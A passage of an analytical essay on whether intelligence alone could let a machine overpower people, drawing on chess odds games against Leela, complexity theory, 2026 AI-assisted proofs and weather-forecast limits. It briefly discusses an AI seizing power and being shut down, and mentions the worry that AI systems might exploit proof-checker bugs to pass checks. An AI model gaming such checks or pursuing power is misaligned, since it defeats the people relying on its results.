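The time allowed matters as much as the network. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former American champion who had advised the Deep Blue team, played eight games against Leela at knight odds, with an hour for each game. He won the match narrowly, according to the score quoted in the forum discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The next day Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, played the same bot with three minutes a game. He drew one game and lost eight, according to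 Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the bots, in the same discussion. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports similar results at rook odds, and Kaufman posted the figures for queen odds in the discussion of Benjamin's match.

| Leela plays without | Human opponents | Human's time per game | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8 | 1 | 0 |
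| a knight | Benjamin, rated 2473 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| a rook | grandmasters in the world's top 50, average 2714 | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| a rook | players in Jerusalem, average 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| the queen | players rated over 3000 for one-minute games on the website Lichess | 1 minute | 338 | 50 | 58 |

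Lichess ratings run far higher than the official ones in the other rows. At rook odds, Leela did about as well against some of the best players in the world at blitz speed as it did against players some 550 points weaker who had an hour and a half each. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated that the slower games raised the quality of human play at rook odds by about 600 points. It also estimated that, in games that long, a human would need a rating of about 2400 (typical of an international master) to score 50 per cent against Leela playing without a rook, and about 2600 (a strong grandmaster) against Leela playing without a knight.

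However, only the humans got the extra time. Leela moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer. It might have done better with longer to think, but given the diminishing returns in ordinary chess, the improvement might have been small.

A smaller change in thinking time had a visible effect in early 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games against Leela, which gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, played with three minutes and no extra time per move, so the organisers added one second per move. Beating Leela usually took more than 70 moves, so the extra second increased a player's time by over a third. Even then, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz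 players, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14.

Leela wins these games by exploiting mistakes. It avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated until the human overlooks something. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. A flawless opponent would win every time, so the size of the handicap that skill can overcome depends on how often the opponent makes mistakes. People make fewer mistakes when they have more time.

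Avoiding defeat is easier than winning. In the discussion under *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), an amateur rated 2082 on Lichess posted three draws against Leela at rook odds in three-minute games. He blocked the position with pawns and moved his king back and forth until the moves repeated. Shortly before, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, had lost a 14-game match to the same bot by 9.5 to 4.5. Leela tends to accept a repetition while it is still losing, so the amateur's draws partly reflect its settings. They also show that a defender with more pieces can sometimes avoid the complicated fight that a cleverer attacker needs.

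Skill also needs enough material to be effective. A side without its queen still has 77 per cent of its opponent's force on the textbook values, which count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a commenter who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games lost several times to Leela when it started without its queen. He won after nine attempts when it started without its knights and bishops. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, he could check each of its possible moves for danger. The same page argues that playing Leela should temper the common intuition that structural advantages usually beat intelligence in a conflict. The results support that for moderate disadvantages, but a machine that began with no army, territory or factories of its own would be much further behind than a player without a queen.

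### Fixed rules, full information and free practice

Chess differs from a struggle for power in ways that mostly favour the machine. Its rules are fixed, so a losing player cannot bring in new pieces, call on allies or cut off the opponent's electricity. The rules also prevent Leela from winning over its opponent's pieces or moving twice while a human is thinking. A wider choice of actions would give a cleverer side more chances to surprise its opponent, but would also make it harder to learn which actions work.

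Both players in chess also see the whole board. Leela receives the exact position of every piece, while a general or a government has to act on partial and sometimes false reports.

Chess engines can also practise with almost no consequences for losing. By December 2025 the odds bots had played more than a million games on Lichess, and their developers could adjust the settings after a run of losses and start again. By contrast, a machine that tried to seize power and failed would reveal its aim, and its opponents could shut it down before it tried again.

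## Open mathematical problems and the limits set by computational complexity

Walsh argued that for some problems no heuristic is good enough, however intelligent its user, even though a good heuristic lets a chess engine ignore nearly every possible game. His argument comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs as it gets larger. These limits apply to every computer, so they might also limit how much a machine could gain from better problem solving. Yet in November 2026 an AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics, and complexity theorists class theorem proving as hard.

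### Easy to check, hard to find

Suppose a caterer has to choose a menu from a list of dishes. Each guest makes three requests, such as "serve the soup", "leave out the fish" and "serve the cake", and is satisfied if the caterer meets at least one of them. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding whether any menu satisfies every guest 3-SAT. Anyone can check a proposed menu by going through the guests one at a time. Finding a menu that works is harder, because *n* dishes, each either on or off the menu, allow 2^*n* menus.

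| Dishes | Time to try every menu at a billion a second | Time on a computer a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 second | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 13 days | 1 second |
| 70 | 37,000 years | 14 days |
| 90 | 39 billion years | 39,000 years |

Every extra dish doubles the work, so the faster computer can handle only about 20 more dishes in the same time. If the work instead grew with the cube of the number of dishes, the computer could handle 100 times as many.

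A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It belongs to NP if every "yes" has short evidence, such as a successful menu, that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, though most experts think they differ. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

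These classes describe worst-case complexity, which is how the computation needed for the hardest instances grows with their size. A menu with 10,000 dishes may still be easy to plan if the guests mostly agree.

Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no method works in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about this program either way.

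### Limits on any machine

The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised such limits in a 2012 reply to Chalmers, and Walsh later made them one of his arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence. Walsh wrote that even exponential improvement cannot overcome computational complexity. In the menu example, a computer that doubled in speed every year could handle only one more dish each year. If the work grew faster than exponentially, the yearly gain would shrink. Greater speed also cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

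Walsh conceded that much of complexity theory is about worst cases and that much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he held that heuristics have limits too.

Theorists have proved such limits for some problems, assuming that P and NP are different. For example, if a traveller wants the cheapest round trip through many cities and ticket prices follow no pattern, no fast method can guarantee a trip that costs less than a thousand times the minimum, or any other fixed multiple. But if the aim is to minimise straight-line distance on a flat map, fast methods can guarantee a route within 1 per cent of the shortest.

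Yampolskiy had gone further than Walsh in an earlier paper. He wrote that if P and NP differ, certain problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and any better solutions will come from additional hardware rather than higher intelligence. The second claim does not follow. For 3-SAT, researchers have found methods that take roughly 1.31^*n* steps in the worst case, leaving aside smaller factors. The growth is still exponential, but 50 dishes take under a million steps instead of about a quadrillion. Better ideas cut the number of steps by a factor of more than a billion, more than the faster computer in the table offers.

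### Whether the limits protect humans

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied to the complexity objection by arguing that an intelligence explosion requires only machines that outperform humans, which does not depend on solving NP-complete problems. Human brains cannot solve large worst-case instances of these problems either, so the limit does not show whether humans or machines are closer to it.

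Yampolskiy similarly argued in his 2017 reply to Walsh that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggested that quantum computers, or some kind of computer not yet invented, could avoid the limits. This second argument is weaker, because theorists do not expect quantum computers to solve NP-complete problems quickly, and nobody knows how to build a machine that could decide what Turing proved undecidable.

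Another difficulty for the objection is that complexity results mainly describe methods that must work on every instance as instances grow without limit, as *10 quick takes about AGI* points out. Practical problems have a particular size, and a nearly perfect answer is often enough. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was less than 0.01% longer than the best possible. It took them until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to prove that his route was the shortest.

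The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, criticised the objection for ignoring additional resources, constant factors and the disproportionate returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. These disproportionate returns matter most for a struggle between humans and machines. If two companies bid for a contract, the one that plans its routes 1 per cent better may win the whole contract. But some contests reward small advantages much less, as the many draws between top chess engines show.

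Walsh's argument therefore fails when it moves from the hardest instances of a problem to the tasks a machine would have to do well to surpass people. It does show that extra computing power can bring only small gains on some tasks, which counts against the assumption that capability must grow in proportion to resources. The replies show that complexity theory leaves room above human ability, but not how much of that room a machine could use or whether using it would give the machine a decisive advantage.

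The limits would probably still matter in a conflict, for example in encryption. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every possible 128-bit key. The blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes AI as bringing most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbroken. A superintelligence that wanted to read an enemy's messages would probably have to steal a key or find a flaw in the software. But this protection depends on unproven assumptions. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not guarantee it, because a code has to be hard to break in typical cases as well as the worst ones.

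AI systems may also overturn assumptions about how hard problems are. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT. According to Eurasia Review, these would refute the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Even if the claims are right, the number of steps could grow faster than any fixed power of *n*, so P versus NP remains open.

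### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proof is a direct test of the complexity objection. *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains that a computer can always check a fully written-out formal proof, but that in a sufficiently rich theory no program can tell for every statement whether a proof exists. Even deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-complete. If worst-case limits were a good guide to practice, machines should make little progress on problems that have defeated mathematicians for decades.

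At the end of 2025, AI companies' claims to have solved open mathematical problems did not hold up well. Many involved the more than 1,000 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben* reports that OpenAI credited GPT-5 with solving ten of them, but the model had only found overlooked solutions on the internet. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in six hours. A proof checker confirmed the proof, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, pointed out that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions.

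Progress was much faster in 2026. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

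OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had followed the same route that he and a colleague were already taking with AI tools. OpenAI accompanied its written proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A successful check of the Lean proof was therefore no evidence that the written proof was correct.

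On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Counts of the results differ. Understanding AI gives 706 significant results, while Torres, summarising a Quanta Magazine report, gives 377, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. In mid-November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, noted that nobody had yet run the full set of tests he recommends on many of the Lean proofs.

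A list of successes also leaves out the failed attempts and their cost. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred cheap attempts is less capable than one that solves it every time, but both can be reported as having solved it. The research organisation Epoch AI has a FrontierMath set of 68 Erdős problems, for which it separates what a model solves on a fixed budget from the results of all attempts combined.

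### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. Few people had expected this so soon. According to Understanding AI, forecasters with strong records had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent, and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

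Independent checking began the same day, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the results. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with Anthropic's own tool Claude Code, but the programs that checked the proof were conventional software. All 175,187 modules of the library compiled without errors. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not added the conclusion as an extra assumption. One independently written checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

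A proof checker does not test whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. For the Riemann hypothesis, this was easier than usual to settle because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal version of the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. A day after the announcement, volunteers reported in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that two separate tools had matched Alpöge's theorem exactly to the Mathlib version. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted the proof. The communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

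Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a more general version for a family of related functions. Sutherland had used one of the two tools to match all five of the library's main theorems to a separate list of statements.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, and as of 2 December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

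This result, too, came from a person working with a machine. Alpöge spent months working with Claude and chose the approach, steering it towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. No expert had achieved the result alone, but nobody knows whether Claude would have found the approach without him.

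### Machines that prove limits on machines

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 relative of P versus NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the conjecture using two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. On a 13 by 13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Mathematicians know a shortcut for the determinant but have never found one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that none exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. This is usually written VP ≠ VNP.

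An internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's 70-page paper and its Lean proof. Anthropic warned in its documentation that no human mathematician had checked it. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that by 27 November three independently written checkers had accepted the Lean proof, but nobody had publicly documented a full review by human experts. OpenAI also supplied a Lean proof, and parts of its argument differ from Anthropic's. Two arguments for the same conclusion make it more likely to be true, though both need expert review.

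The result does not settle P versus NP. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Varun Kanade, a computer scientist at Oxford, thought it might bring researchers closer to an answer but that they would probably need new approaches. According to Root.cz, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that for the first time he felt a proof that P and NP differ might not be far away.

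If the AI-generated proofs of Valiant's conjecture are correct, no later AI system, however intelligent, will find a fast general way to calculate permanents using only addition and multiplication.

OpenAI claimed another such limit on 24 November, along with a faster method for multiplying large matrices, or grids of numbers. This multiplication takes up much of the computation in modern AI. Doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by eight with the school method. OpenAI claimed a method for which the factor is only about 4.8 on very large matrices, and a proof that no method of this kind can have a lower one. It formalised its main claims in Lean, but Root.cz cautions that the practical benefit depends on how well the method runs on real hardware. A method that is faster only on enormous matrices might never speed up an AI system, and if it did, the claimed limit would restrict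 how large the speed-up could be.

### Why mathematics suits machines

An AI system can propose thousands of flawed arguments on the way to a good one, and a proof checker will reject them with little computation. Checking requires no experiment, and a failed attempt does no harm. The checker can also be simple. Lean uses a small section of code, the kernel, to verify each step from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

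Proofs written for human readers take much longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a general version of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

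Automatic proof checkers can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that powerful AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen any system do this without being asked, but he built a checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it is correct. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

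Bostrom had used the Riemann hypothesis in an argument about superintelligence, imagining a machine that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to Alpöge's proof by calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI said Yudkowsky could be right, but that the models' ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

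The 2026 results are strong evidence against the idea that worst-case complexity keeps machines near human level. They are weaker evidence about tasks whose results are slow or unclear, unlike those of proofs and chess games.

### Calculating the properties of matter

Physicists know the equations that govern electrons, but exact calculation is intractable, so researchers designing new materials have to rely on approximations and experiments. In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), the blogger titotal used simulations of electrons in materials to argue that knowing the equations is not enough to design new ones.

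One example is a material's band gap, the energy that frees an electron to carry a current. It largely determines whether the material can serve in a computer chip. An exact calculation has to describe all the electrons together, because each one affects the others. Dividing a small box into ten steps in each direction gives one electron 1,000 possible positions, two electrons a million combinations, and the 14 electrons of a silicon atom 10^42. A computer with a million times as much memory could handle only two more electrons.

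Physicists avoid this with density functional theory, which works with the overall density of electrons instead of every combination of positions. This takes only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. But they have to approximate one part of the energy, because nobody has a practical exact formula for it. The simplest approximations put silicon's band gap at about half its measured value of 1.1 electronvolts. More elaborate methods do better, but for an unfamiliar material researchers need measurements to find out which method to trust.

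Complexity theory is a more useful guide here than it was for Swedish routes. In the forum discussion *Complexity no bar to AI*, a commenter objected to Gwern's essay, arguing that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially when it describes approximate answers to average cases. The commenter gave simulating quantum mechanics as an example of a hard problem. Yampolskiy's appeal to quantum computers is also more persuasive in this case, because a large enough quantum computer could represent the electrons without an astronomically large table.

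A machine might also avoid exact calculation. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the equations for their electrons. It learned to do so from more than 100,000 shapes that experimenters had measured over several decades. With such data, a clever system can make predictions that would be infeasible to calculate from first principles, but if the data don't exist, somebody has to collect them first.

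This makes checking much slower than in mathematics. A computer checked 17 million lines of proof in less than half an hour. To check a thousand proposed materials, a laboratory has to make and measure a thousand samples, and some may be difficult to make. Similarly, a machine that tried to design a new weapon could rule out many bad designs by calculation, but it would need equipment, materials and repeated tests to find out whether the remaining ones worked.

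## Weather forecasts and the limits of fuller information

A machine with more data than any human and a better model of the world might foresee consequences that people miss. In 1814, the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace described the extreme case, a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the future as surely as the past. A real machine would need to know much less, since it would only have to see further ahead than its opponents.

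Weather forecasting is a good test because it has advantages most kinds of prediction lack. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure the atmosphere around the clock, while the knowledge needed to plan an economy is scattered among millions of people. Physicists have known the main laws of atmospheric motion for more than a century, and every forecast is scored within days. If forecasts still fail beyond some point, poor data and unknown laws are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

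### How small errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to repeat part of a simple computer simulation of the weather. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two no longer resembled each other. The program contained no randomness, so the divergence came entirely from the initial difference of about one part in 4,000. In systems like this, which scientists call chaotic, tiny errors grow so fast that long-range prediction fails even when the laws are known.

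Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. If forecasters measured the atmosphere ten times more precisely, their errors would start at a tenth of the size and take about 3.3 doublings, or five days, to reach the old starting size. Forecasts would therefore stay good for five days longer. In general, measuring *k* times more precisely adds 1.5 × log₂ *k* days. A hundredfold improvement in precision adds ten days, and a millionfold improvement adds only thirty.

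Lorenz argued in 1969 that the returns could be even worse. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, double much faster than errors in a storm system, and they spread from the small features to the large ones. Better measurements leave only errors in smaller features, which grow faster, so each tenfold improvement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first added five days, the second two and a half, and so on, no amount of precision could add more than ten days in total, a limit that is the butterfly effect in its strict sense.

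### The estimate of two weeks

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this with the model the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses for its daily forecasts. They started groups of ten runs from slightly different conditions and measured how long the runs took to become as different from each other as the weather on randomly chosen days in the same season. When the starting differences matched the errors in current measurements, this took 10 to 12 days. When they were a tenth as large, it took 14 or 15 days. The smaller differences grew to the size of the larger ones in three or four days, which implies that they doubled about once a day.

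One case was a cold spell in January 2016, when temperatures in most of northern Europe were more than 5°C below normal. A forecast made 15 days earlier missed it. Another run, whose starting conditions differed by only a tenth of the usual measurement error, predicted slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States, where temperatures turned out normal or mild.

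The team fitted the growth of the error to an equation:

dε/dt = (*a*ε + *b*)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the size of the error, which reaches 1 when the forecast is no better than a random guess. The term *a*ε gives exponential growth. The constant *b* stands for errors that thunderstorms and other small-scale processes add even when ε is almost zero. Because of *b*, reducing the initial ε to one ten-billionth would gain perhaps a few hours, or even minutes, beyond what the tenfold improvement already gained.

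Forecasters still have room to improve before they reach this limit. In 2019, ECMWF's forecasts were useful up to about ten days ahead, compared with seven days thirty years earlier. Zhang and his colleagues estimated that halving the error in the starting conditions would add about two more days. Features less than 200 kilometres across were much less predictable, with a limit of under three days.

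These experiments compare a model with itself, so they measure chaos in the model rather than in the atmosphere. A more detailed American model gave similar results, but the team could run only one pair of simulations with it. In other simulations, the limit came somewhat later. In Hosansky's *Confronting the unpredictable* (2019), the atmospheric scientist Falko Judt put it at two to three weeks for day-to-day weather.

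### What machine learning changed

Neural networks now rival physics-based models at forecasting weather, without solving the equations of motion. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather how the atmosphere changes over 6 to 24 hours, then make longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures and use orders of magnitude less computing.

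Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone. One estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records, but this assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and expect the weather to develop in the same way. Networks avoid this limit and can forecast well from 40 years of records because they learn general patterns, partly from similar events in other regions.

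But the new models have reduced the computing needed for forecasts far more than they have extended their range. A network that Hassanzadeh and his colleagues trained stayed skilful for 9.1 days, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather for 9.3. Both figures are close to Zhang's ten days for a physics-based model, though the tests were not identical. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, describe such models as excellent for up to 15 days. When they ran nine such models for a simulated year, the failures included forecasts that became numerically unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons.

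More complete data can make these forecasts worse. Hassanzadeh's team trained networks on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. Networks given all the variables at every time step predicted the slow ones about seven times less accurately than networks given only the slow ones at longer intervals. The same happened with Pangu-Weather, which has versions with different time steps. Forecasts from the version that moves forward one hour at a time were skilful for only two days.

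According to the researchers, networks trained on coarse data learn the average effect of small, fast processes but don't reproduce how quickly errors in those processes grow. This is also why the networks lack the butterfly effect. An ideal reasoner could never do worse with extra data, because it could ignore the additions, but a real system has to learn what to ignore, much as a chess engine has to learn which moves to discard.

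Neural networks are poor at forecasting extremes unlike anything in their training data, and Hassanzadeh and his colleagues suggest that the coarseness of the data may be part of the reason. A machine that relied on similar methods in a conflict might be least reliable when events had no precedent.

Beyond two weeks, the most promising approach is to forecast the weather in less detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It was about as good as ECMWF's physics-based system overall, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A model in *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) also matched ECMWF at long range, after training on more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model. These forecasts can help a farmer or an energy company judge whether next month will be wetter than usual, but not whether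 it will rain on a particular day.

### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They asked whether any starting conditions close to the measured ones would let Google DeepMind's GraphCast model follow the real weather for longer.

They took the recorded state of the atmosphere at one time in 2020, ran a forecast from it and compared the result with the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the error. They adjusted all the values slightly in the direction that reduced it and ran the forecast again. They began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it by three days at a time. For the longest forecasts, of 32 days, this meant nearly 600 rounds of adjustment. These took about four hours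 on one graphics processor, or about 25 seconds each on average, which shows that the models need little computing power to run.

Across 732 starting times, the squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of 61, forecasts met the usual standard of skill for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than ordinary forecasts after 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in measuring the atmosphere.

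Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on weather that had not happened yet. When Vonich and Hakim averaged the adjustments over the year and added the average to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each date, and they knew of no way to find those in advance.

The result could still matter for theory, because the standard view is that small-scale errors spoil a forecast within about two weeks, however accurate its starting conditions are. Vonich and Hakim suggested that these errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, so that the atmosphere is predictable for longer. But the adjusted conditions might have made up for faults in GraphCast. When they started Pangu-Weather from the same conditions, its error after four days fell by 21 per cent, compared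 with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

Their later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened this doubt. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights for each forecast. This cut the average error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting conditions. They then adjusted the starting conditions again, but accepted a change only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. On a related measure of error, GraphCast's improvement from adjusting only the starting conditions fell from 79 to 31 per cent. They are now unsure whether the 30-day result shows a longer limit.

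Two weeks therefore remains a reasonable estimate of the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather, though the estimate depends on models. Even if the true limit were a month, forecasters would need far more precise measurements to get near it.

### Pinball and the general argument from chaos

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson applied the lesson from weather to machine intelligence in AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). They argued that a machine might be unable to do much better than people because a task is either so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or so hard that no intelligence could do it well. Chaos creates tasks of the second kind. Every measurement has some error, and quantum physics sets a minimum that no instrument can avoid. Once chaos has amplified that minimum error to a visible size, even unlimited intelligence cannot predict what comes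 next.

Their simplest example is pinball. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of about 244 million (5¹²), enough to turn an atom-sized error into one the size of a bumper. Someone who measured the ball's position to within a hundredth of a millimetre could predict about five bounces, and measuring it 100,000 times more precisely would add only seven more.

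Heninger and Johnson accepted that some aspects of chaotic systems can be predicted. Many of these systems have stable averages, which is why people can describe a region's climate without knowing next month's weather. In others, the averages also shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson suspected that parts of human behaviour are chaotic too, which would make people harder to manipulate.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a sound argument about the systems it describes, but it does not show how many important systems are as hard to predict as pinball. Astronomers, for example, can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A machine could also fall well short of omniscience and still predict much better than people, as one commenter objected.

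### Whether complex systems can be modelled at all

Landgrebe and Smith (2022) make a much stronger claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a form that runs on a computer. They conclude that no computer will ever equal human intelligence. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, they say that models can never fully capture the climate either.

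Landgrebe and Smith treat chaos as only one of seven features that make a system complex. Two others are that the system keeps drawing in energy, and so does not settle down, and that its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing. Simon (2023), reviewing their book, agreed that such features make good approximations harder to find, but pointed out that Landgrebe and Smith need to show far more than that approximations sometimes fail. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that they had shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one.

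Weather forecasting suggests that a model can be very useful without being complete. The atmosphere is chaotic and constantly takes in energy from the sun, and no model represents every cloud, yet forecasts are useful more than a week ahead. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) also reports Smith's claim that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules but cannot discover the rules of just any activity in an open environment. Neural networks that forecast weather learned how the atmosphere behaves without being given its equations, which counts against a broad reading of this claim, but their trouble with unprecedented extremes gives it some support. Neither fact settles whether a computer could equal a human mind.

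### Steering instead of predicting

In reply to arguments like AI Impacts', the essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if planning required accurate prediction of chaotic systems, humans could not plan either. The important question is how much predictable structure people have failed to find. The essay argues that there is no good reason to assume little is left, but it gives no reason to assume that much is. For day-to-day weather, the remaining gain is estimated at about five more days of forecast range.

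The essay adds that an agent can sometimes make a chaotic system predictable by controlling it. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough can hold it upright. Skilled pinball players similarly try to keep the ball away from the bumpers.

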